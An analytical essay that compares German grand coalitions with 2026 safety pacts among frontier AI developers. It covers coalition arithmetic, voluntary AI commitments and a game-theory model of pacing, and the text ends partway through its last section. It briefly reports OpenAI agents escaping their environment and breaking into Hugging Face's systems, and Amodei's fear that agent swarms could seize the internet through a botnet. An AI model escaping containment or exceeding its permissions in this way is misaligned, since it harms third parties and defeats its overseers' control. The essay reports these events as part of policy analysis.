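# German grand coalitions and safety pacts between AI developers: do they stabilise commitments or shut out newcomers?

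## What a grand coalition is and how Germany has used it

A German grand coalition is a government formed by the country's two traditional rivals, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats. In 2026 the leading AI developers, who are also rivals, began to agree on common safety standards and a slower pace. Do agreements between the strongest competitors make their commitments more stable, or do they shut out newcomers?

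Germany has formed five grand coalitions over sixty years, in large part because of its electoral law.

### Why German governments need partners

Germans elect the Bundestag, the federal parliament, by proportional representation. Each voter marks a local candidate and a party list, and a party's share of the list votes determines its share of the seats. To get a proportional share, a party must win at least 5% of the list votes nationwide or at least three constituencies. Parties of national minorities, such as the Danes in the north, are exempt. The 5% threshold dates from the first federal election in 1949, when it applied state by state. Its defenders point to the Weimar Republic of 1919 to 1933, where a dozen or more parties sat in parliament and cabinets seldom lasted a year.

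Votes for parties below the threshold don't count when seats are allocated, so every party above it gets a slightly larger share. In most years this changes nothing important, but in 2025 it determined who could govern. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats together won 44.9% of the vote. The parties that entered the Bundestag won about 86% between them, which gave the two blocs 52% of the seats (44.9 divided by 86). The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a party barely a year old, won 4.98% and missed the threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes. If it had entered parliament, the two blocs would have held 49% of the seats (44.9 divided by 91) and needed a third partner.

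"Christian Democrats" here means two parties, the CSU, which runs only in Bavaria, and the CDU, which runs in the other fifteen states. They sit as one group in the Bundestag, called CDU/CSU or "the Union". Their old rival is the Social Democratic Party (SPD). The smaller parties have included the pro-market FDP, later the Greens and the Left, and since 2013 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). A single bloc has won more than half the vote only once, when the CDU/CSU did so in 1957.

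The constitution makes it hard to govern without a majority. A candidate for chancellor needs the votes of more than half of all members, at present 316 of 630. The president can appoint somebody with fewer votes only after two weeks of failed attempts. Removing a chancellor is harder still, because the Bundestag can do it only by electing a successor in the same vote. A party can therefore leave its coalition, but it can't easily replace the government.

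### How large a coalition should be

According to one well-known theory, two large rivals should not govern together. The American political scientist William Riker, in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), treated government as a fixed prize of ministries and influence that the winners divide. A partner whose votes the others don't need still wants a share, so the others do better without it. Politicians who know how everybody will vote should therefore build a coalition just big enough to win.

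In the loose version of the idea, a coalition is *minimal* winning if it loses its majority when any member leaves. In the strict version, it is *minimum* winning if, in addition, no other possible majority has fewer seats. Every German grand coalition passes the loose test, since neither bloc could have governed alone, but the one formed in 1966 failed the strict test. After the 1965 election the CDU/CSU had 245 seats, the SPD 202 and the FDP 49. A majority required 249, so any two of the three could have formed a government. By Riker's reasoning, the SPD and FDP should have governed with 251 seats, but the CDU/CSU and SPD formed a coalition with 447.

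Riker allowed an exception for leaders who can't be sure of their own followers, who will want a larger majority than they strictly need. That fits 1966 fairly well, because leading Social Democrats doubted that a chancellor could win a secret ballot when a coalition with the FDP would have only two votes to spare. It doesn't explain the later cases. In 2005 and 2013, the SPD, Greens and Left together had majorities (327 of 614 seats, then 320 of 631) much smaller than the grand coalition's, but the SPD would not govern with the Left. When parties refuse certain partners on principle, the smallest majority the seat counts allow may be impossible to form.

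In cooperative game theory, by contrast, a "grand coalition" includes *all* the players. In the Bundestag, that would be a government of every party, including the AfD and the Left, with no opposition. Germany has never had one. An agreement among the few leading AI developers resembles the German kind because some developers remain outside it, while an agreement that every developer joined would be a grand coalition in the game theorists' sense.

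### The five federal grand coalitions

| In office | Chancellor | Seats of CDU/CSU and SPD | Share of the Bundestag | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1969 | Kurt Georg Kiesinger (CDU) | 447 of 496 | 90% | 87% |
| 2005–2009 | Angela Merkel (CDU) | 448 of 614 | 73% | 69% |
| 2013–2017 | Angela Merkel (CDU) | 504 of 631 | 80% | 67% |
| 2018–2021 | Angela Merkel (CDU) | 399 of 709 | 56% | 53% |
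| since 2025 | Friedrich Merz (CDU) | 328 of 630 | 52% | 45% |

Seat counts are based on the preceding election results. The 1966 count excludes the 22 members from West Berlin, who did not have full voting rights.

Merz's government, the latest of the five, is small for a grand coalition. It has twelve seats more than it needs for a majority, and its two blocs together won less than half the vote. Its 328 seats are the smallest majority that any combination of parties in the 2025 Bundestag could form, so it is the only one of the five that Riker would have predicted. It also no longer unites the two largest blocs, since the AfD won 152 seats and the SPD 120. German newspapers still write "GroKo", short for *Große Koalition*, though many prefer "Schwarz-Rot", black-red, after the party colours.

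The first grand coalition formed after the FDP's ministers left Ludwig Erhard's government in October 1966 in a budget dispute over tax increases, as the country slid into its first postwar recession. The CDU/CSU turned to the SPD, which had never held federal office in the postwar republic. Their government, led by Kurt Georg Kiesinger, added emergency powers to the constitution. It also planned to change the voting system in a way that would have threatened the FDP's existence, but dropped the plan. The coalition ended with the regular election of 1969. The SPD and FDP, which had passed up a similarly small majority in 1966, then formed a government with 254 of 496 seats.

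After the 2005 election, neither of the usual camps had the 308 seats needed for a majority. The CDU/CSU and FDP had 287, and the SPD and Greens had 273. The Left held 54, but neither camp would take it as a partner. The CDU/CSU and SPD therefore formed a grand coalition, Merkel's first government. It lasted the full four years and ended when the CDU/CSU and FDP won a majority together in 2009. The SPD's share of the vote fell from 34% to 23% in that election.

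Four years later Merkel came within five seats of governing alone, but she lost her coalition partner when the FDP won only 4.8% and dropped out of the Bundestag for the first time. The AfD, founded that February, also missed the threshold, with 4.7%. The SPD asked its members whether to join a grand coalition, and about three quarters said yes. The coalition held four-fifths of the seats, which left the opposition too small to use some of its parliamentary rights. Both blocs lost heavily in 2017, and SPD leaders announced on election night that they would go into opposition.

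The SPD did not stay in opposition. The CDU/CSU, FDP and Greens negotiated for weeks until the FDP broke off the talks, and President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, a Social Democrat, pressed the parties to reconsider. Two thirds of the SPD's voting members approved a new agreement with Merkel, who took office in March 2018, almost six months after the election. Although neither side had wanted this coalition, it too lasted its full term. In 2021 the SPD narrowly came first and formed a government with the Greens and FDP under Olaf Scholz.

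Scholz's three-party government broke up in November 2024, again over the budget, when he dismissed his FDP finance minister. After the early election of February 2025, only two pairs of parties had a majority: CDU/CSU and SPD with 328 seats, and CDU/CSU and AfD with 360. Merz had ruled out a coalition with the AfD.

All four completed grand coalitions lasted until the next regular election. Governments that included the FDP broke up mid-term in 1966, 1982 and 2024. Four cases don't prove much, and the grand coalitions may have lasted partly because the partners had no workable alternative coalition. But the record is some evidence that large rivals can keep a bargain with each other.

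### The firewall

Political scientists use the term *cordon sanitaire* for other parties' standing refusal to govern or vote with a party they regard as extremist. The term originally referred to a line of guards closing off a district with plague. Belgian parties made its political use common around 1990, in their dealings with the Flemish nationalist Vlaams Blok. Germans call such a refusal a *Brandmauer*, or firewall.

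No party has governed with the AfD at federal level since its founding in 2013. The CDU made this a rule in December 2018, when delegates at its Hamburg party conference rejected "coalitions and similar forms of cooperation" with both the AfD and the Left. The SPD gives up almost nothing by refusing to work with the AfD, as the two would hardly find common ground anyway, but the CDU/CSU gives up an alternative majority. This also strengthens the SPD's bargaining position, since the SPD, with 16% of the vote, is now the only partner with which the CDU/CSU can form a two-party majority government.

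Delegates did not define "similar forms of cooperation", and the rule is hard to enforce when members vote in secret. In February 2020 CDU legislators in the state of Thuringia voted with the AfD to make an FDP politician premier. The CDU's national leader, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, tried to intervene and lost the party leadership over the attempt, according to the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Was der Siegmund-Sieg für Merz und Co. bedeutet*.

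### The Merz government at the end of 2026

Merz's coalition lacked trust from its first day. On 6 May 2025 he became the first candidate for chancellor in the republic's history to fail on the first ballot. He got 310 votes, although the coalition had 328 members. He got 325 in a second ballot that afternoon. Because the vote was secret, nobody has established who the eighteen or more defectors were, or which party they came from.

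The decline since then has been uneven. At the end of June 2026 a pension package and a deal for the municipalities had improved the mood in the coalition, and even Merz's critics in his own party were celebrating him, according to Tageblatt's *Friedrich Merz und das Wunder von Berlin* (2026). In September the CDU lost badly in state elections in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Berlin, and Merz responded by recommitting himself to the SPD, as dpa-AFX's *Merz bekennt sich zur Koalition mit der SPD* (2026) recorded. By 10 October The Irish Times, in *Germany's political centre is not holding. It is turning on itself* (2026), described a coalition close to collapse, in which each side accused the other of flirting with extremists. The parliamentary group leaders had just texted their members to assure them that the coalition knew its responsibility in a "historic test", according to ntv's *Fraktionsspitzen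 schicken SMS nach Koalitionsausschuss* (2026).

Within days the SPD's Bärbel Bas resigned from two posts at once, and there was an accusation of "inhumanity" between the partners, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Eigentlich wollte sich die CDU in Ruhe neu sortieren* (2026). Merz said he wanted the coalition to last, though not at any price. When further changes at the top of the SPD looked likely in November, he took the more legalistic position that the coalition agreement holds whoever leads the SPD. Neither he nor the CSU's leader, Markus Söder, saw a reason to renegotiate, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kanzler* (2026). On this view, a coalition agreement binds parties, and a change of personnel doesn't reopen it.

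The 2027 budget tested the claim within about a week. The Bundestag's budget committee normally closes the last gaps in a long final session. This time it could not, because the coalition committee, where the party leaders settle their disputes, intervened afterwards. The budget experts of both groups then rebuked their own leaders in open parliament, while Merz and his SPD finance minister and vice-chancellor, Lars Klingbeil, sat side by side on the government bench. Walsroder Zeitung's *Die Koalition der Unwilligen* (2026) quoted the SPD's budget spokesman, Thorsten Rudolph, warning that this must remain a one-off, and a deputy leader of the CDU/CSU group shared the criticism. There was as much anger within each party as between them. Unnamed Union members and Social Democrats made a more damaging complaint in the same article, saying of Merz and Klingbeil respectively that they did not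 know how to govern together.

The coalition's dispute over pensions was a more ordinary one, about whether one side had kept its word. On 27 November Alexander Schweitzer, Bas's successor as labour minister, sent his pension bill to the other ministries without first agreeing it with the CDU/CSU. The bill kept early retirement on a full pension and only restricted who was entitled to it. The CDU/CSU called this a breach of promise, because Bas had undertaken to abolish early retirement on a full pension. Its deputy group leader Johannes Winkel added that the bill reduced the planned funded pension to a non-binding declaration of intent. Löwe (2026), in *Zoff bei Schwarz-Rot eskaliert*, described the dispute and repeated speculation from the tabloid *Bild* that the coalition might fall around 8 December. The speculation deserves little weight, since it is one tabloid's guess.

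Neither partner has an obvious reason to want an election. In Infratest's poll of 1,426 people for the broadcaster ARD in early December, the AfD stood at 27% and the CDU/CSU at 20%, according to fuldainfo's *Infratest* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026) reported that 85% of respondents in the same poll were dissatisfied with Merz. Both coalition partners would probably negotiate from a weaker position after an election, and that may hold the government together better than anything in the coalition agreement.

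On 8 December, the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund premier with 44 of 83 votes (Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt, *Ulrich Siegmund (AfD) ist Ministerpräsident*, 2026). He was the first AfD politician to head a state government. The AfD has 39 seats, three short of a majority, so at least five members of other parties must have voted for him in the secret ballot.

Suspicion fell on the CDU. The leaders of the CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag said they were certain that no Christian Democrat had voted for Siegmund, but they could not prove it. According to a dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, the question would strain trust in the coalition for as long as nobody owned up. Before the vote, Merz and his general secretary had threatened to expel anyone who provably voted for an AfD candidate, but they could act on that threat only if the person was identified. That evening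 the CDU's national executive met online to make an example of Mike Mohring, once the party's leader in Thuringia. It wanted to expel him because Siegmund intended to make him state secretary for finance.

Even so, the coalition's leaders in Berlin showed unity. A few hours before the vote, Thorsten Frei and Matthias Miersch, who lead the CDU/CSU and SPD groups, released a joint video on Instagram, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Was der Siegmund-Sieg für die Bundespolitik bedeutet* (2026). Manuela Schwesig, the SPD premier of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and a possible future leader of her party, publicly asked what Merz had done in recent months to prevent such a result. But Boris Pistorius, the defence minister and also of the SPD, said the coalition must not suffer for what had happened in Magdeburg, because that would only multiply the effect of the AfD's victory.

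## What the leading AI developers have agreed so far

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have signed a series of short texts, each with a different set of signatories, whereas a German coalition sets out its agreement in one document whose signatories anyone can look up. Most of the developers' promises concern testing and disclosure. Slowing down together became a serious proposal only in the summer of 2026.

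The three most important companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train very large models. Companies like these are *frontier developers*, meaning that they train models at or near the highest current capability. A *safety pact* is any agreement between competing developers on safety standards, testing or pace, whether or not it is legally binding.

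### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect trained parameters from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, made similar promises that September.

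Five days after the White House ceremony, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum admits only companies that develop and deploy frontier models, so a newcomer cannot help write the best practices until it does the same.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. On paper this is arguably still the strongest promise that any large group of developers has made, because it covers development as well as release. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds. Newcomers signed alongside established developers. The signatories included xAI, then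 about a year old, the French company Mistral, which makes open-weight models (models that anybody can download and run), and Zhipu, from Beijing.

### From a staff statement to Amodei's plan

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On 4 June, it disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development. No frontier developer had explicitly asked for such a mechanism before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

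OpenAI followed the next Monday, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if safety work needed time to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a slowdown to be coordinated because of the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in the Axios headline. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone loses ground to the rest.

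Employees of the leading companies made the same argument on 28 July in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition put every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They did not call for a slowdown to begin.

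On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a request to the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026), and Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,200 the next day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed along with several of his co-founders. So did Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Stephanie Chan, another signatory, wrote that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

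All of them signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit their employers to anything. Not every signatory worked for an established company. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a startup founded in 2025, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The White House had already brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy. They weren't allowed to read the framework, which made it hard for them to follow.

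An accident that summer made the argument about pace more urgent. A group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

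Amodei (2026) published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents behaves. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei knows more about unreleased models than almost any outsider, but his company sells the technology and has a large commercial stake in whatever rules follow.

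His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors, for example from the evaluation group METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The assessors verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies.
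2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei acknowledged that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

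Amodei insisted that pacing would not stop model training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment research. He had rejected the same idea in 2023, arguing that models were then too weak for anybody to learn much from studying them.

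The second step most resembles a coalition between rivals. Only frontier developers take part, and Chinese developers are excluded on political grounds, whatever their safety record. They can join only through their government, in the third step. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but critics who regard pacing as protection for the leading companies could cite the same sentence, because the leader keeps its position if all participants slow down by the same amount.

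After the essay, OpenAI confirmed talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the proposal was no longer only one company's wish. OpenAI's conduct that month was more ambiguous. On 29 September Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

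### The White House Accord

Also on 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman. Unlike the other companies, Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which the others train their models.

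The accord consists of a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical harm. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
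2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they bring up.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large banks organise risk control in much the same way, and the model is reasonable. It checks whether a company has controls and whether they work. But the four layers don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, and they don't limit how fast it may proceed. The third layer is also weaker than the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, because an auditor can do that job in periodic visits. The later discussion of policy change covers what happened to the rest of his proposal.

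The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This may be the most important clause for newcomers. The meetings are the industry's closest equivalent to the coalition committee in Berlin. According to Mascellino, the signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Rules that six companies wrote for themselves could then become obligations for other developers.

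The commitments currently have no legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball pointed out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission is significant because the commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, which is one of the few ways a voluntary commitment can acquire legal force in the United States.

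The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". In Basu's account, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the work as finished and declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who was not involved, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the accord was for the time being a substitute for a federal law.

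The global part of Amodei's plan made mixed progress. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. But within days of the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### The Paris Call and Amodei's second essay

The next agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, had a much broader membership. A group of governments and companies signed it on 9 November, but the official copies list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society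 organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI and the civil society groups.

The wording differs slightly too. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where results are urgent, and the Dutch copy adds verification. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which may explain the discrepancies. The added word is in a preamble and changes no company's duties, but a pact between rivals depends on verification.

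Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Frontier developers further promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified independent assessors "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices and arrangements. These qualifications would probably let a company claim that it had kept its promise without changing its outside testing.

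The developers made a firmer commitment on shutdowns. They agreed to have fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use before release, but they set no rule for when to use them. They also agreed to share information on serious incidents, including with each other, and to explore whether they need a new mechanism for doing so.

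The developers looked for a compromise on open-weight models. They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do this without the developer knowing. But the declaration also aims to preserve the benefits of open weights for research, innovation and safety. The signatories included companies with a direct interest in the question, as Mistral and Black Forest Labs release open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed only months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

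Amodei returned to his plan that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and sketched a law for frontier AI based on five principles:

1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors
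5. pacing the frontier as a whole

He wrote that Anthropic had taken some first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered it neither feasible nor desirable to stop or pause AI development. This is in slight tension with Anthropic's call in June for a pause mechanism, though it is possible to support having such a mechanism without wanting to use it.

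He had also changed how he described the second step. In September, frontier companies were to coordinate on standards and limits, with governments helping where the law was an obstacle. In his November summary, democratic governments and industry were to "work together to govern the pace of AI", and most of what the new essay proposed was legislation. An agreement among companies binds, at most, the companies that join it, while a law also binds companies that refused to join or were never asked.

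### Which of these commitments bind

Much of this record consists of statements about what somebody ought to do, including the June proposals, *Pacing the Frontier*, the second and third steps of Amodei's first essay, and the law he outlined in the second. They show what influential people say they want, which has some value as evidence because Amodei and Pachocki would find it embarrassing to reverse themselves in public. But they contain no promises that anyone could break.

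The promises in the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments, the accord and the Paris Call are all voluntary, as is Anthropic's undertaking to admit embedded evaluators. That undertaking is narrower than the others but easier to check, because the evaluators either have access or don't. It is also the only one of the recent promises that a single company made without waiting for its rivals.

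Binding rules have come from legislatures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't apply to most newcomers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. Much therefore depends on how the state applies the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders. Private lawsuits may add some pressure. Duball described a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company can't use its agents' autonomy as a defence.

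The European Union's AI Act also imposes legal duties on providers of the most capable models. In 2025 the European Commission offered companies a code of practice as a convenient way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the act, whereas a company that declines the accord or the Paris Call takes on no obligation.

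Neither the California law nor the European one limits how fast developers may advance AI. A mutual promise to slow down would be the form of cooperation most like a coalition bargain, but it has so far only reached the stage of talks.

### Two companies or six?

The comparison with a grand coalition assumes that there are two large rivals who have come together. The signatures only partly support that.

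| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cohere | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mistral | no | yes | no | yes |
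| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hugging Face | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhipu | no | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no |

The 2023 and 2024 columns include companies that joined after the first signing, such as Nvidia in both cases. The table leaves out some smaller signatories.

If the industry has counterparts to the CDU/CSU and the SPD, OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious candidates. They are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call, and they were the first two frontier developers to call for a coordinated way of slowing down, within days of each other. They are also fierce competitors. According to Basu, in September Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that it hoped would value it at more than $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

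The lists of signatories are limited evidence of what each company thinks about safety. A company can stay away from a summit for reasons unrelated to its views on safety. Four companies signed the accord but not the Paris Call, which does not mean that they rejected the idea of pacing, and the US government did not sign in Paris either. Signing is also weak evidence of commitment when a text requires little.

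The stronger objection to a two-member bloc is that it leaves out Google, which trains frontier models and took part in the talks that OpenAI confirmed. A Bundestag majority can pass a law that binds everyone in the country, including people who voted for the parties that opposed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such power over Google. If they slowed down and Google carried on, Google would take the lead, and the most advanced models would arrive about as soon as they would have anyway. A pacing agreement therefore needs, rather than a fixed majority, every developer that could quickly take the lead, which at present means at least these three.

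Whether a coordinated slowdown also needs Meta and xAI depends on how far behind they are and how quickly they could catch up, which outsiders can only estimate. Both have agreed to the four layers of control, so six companies have agreed to internal checks and audits, or five without Nvidia. The group for a slowdown is smaller. It consists of two companies whose leaders have publicly asked for one and a third whose participation they need.

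## When two rivals keep an agreement, and when an outsider breaks it

If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to slow down, and the promise was voluntary like their earlier ones, no court would enforce it. Each would keep the promise only as long as doing so served it better than racing ahead. Game theory has a standard account of when two parties keep such promises, and a small addition to it shows how a third party can affect them.

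### A promise between two rivals

Suppose that two developers each choose, in every period, between restraint and racing. The prisoner's dilemma assigns a payoff to each combination:

- *T*, the temptation, goes to a developer that races while the other holds back.
- *R*, the reward, goes to both if both hold back.
- *P*, the punishment, goes to both if both race.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a developer that holds back alone.

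The payoffs rank in that order, with *T* the highest. If the developers play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get *P*, although both would prefer *R*.

Repetition changes this, because a rival that cheats today may lose the other's restraint tomorrow. The discount factor, *d*, measures how much the next period counts compared with the current one. At *d* = 0.6, a dollar in the next period is worth 60 cents now. The discount reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. For instance, the AI race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ends with probability 0.2 after each round from the fifth onwards, so even a perfectly patient player then has a *d* of 0.8.

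Now let each developer hold back until the other breaks the agreement, and then race for ever. A developer that keeps the agreement earns *R* in every period, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). One that breaks it earns *T* once and *P* in every later period, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and that simplifies to:

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

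The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus what the cheat loses in each later period. *S* drops out because the developer never holds back alone, whether it keeps the agreement or breaks it.

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At *d* = 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 6.5, so both developers keep it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real payoffs.

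### Adding an outsider

Suppose a third developer stays outside the agreement and has a probability *q* of catching up in each period. Once it does, the partners see no point in holding back and race from then on. The agreement now survives into the next period only with probability 1 − *q*, so the future rewards of restraint shrink by that factor. The condition becomes:

*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

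With the same payoffs and *d* = 0.6, a modest change in *q* decides the outcome:

| *q* | *d*(1 − *q*) | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 7.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 6.85 | 6.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 6.35 | 6.50 |

The partners abandon restraint once *q* exceeds 1/6. At *q* = 0.2, the prospect of a newcomer is enough to make them start racing immediately, even though the outsider would need five periods on average to catch up.

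The partners are more likely to keep their agreement if they don't know when it will end. If they knew the date, both would race in the last period before it, because neither would have any future restraint from the other to lose. Expecting this, they would have no reason to hold back in the period before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the present.

The condition also implies that anything that lowers *q* makes the pact more stable, including rules that make it harder for newcomers to reach the frontier. Members therefore have a reason to want such rules even if they care only about safety, and an observer can't easily tell a safety motive from a commercial one.

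### When racing endangers the racers

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the only harm when both firms race is lower profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, added the possibility that racing destroys both firms. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

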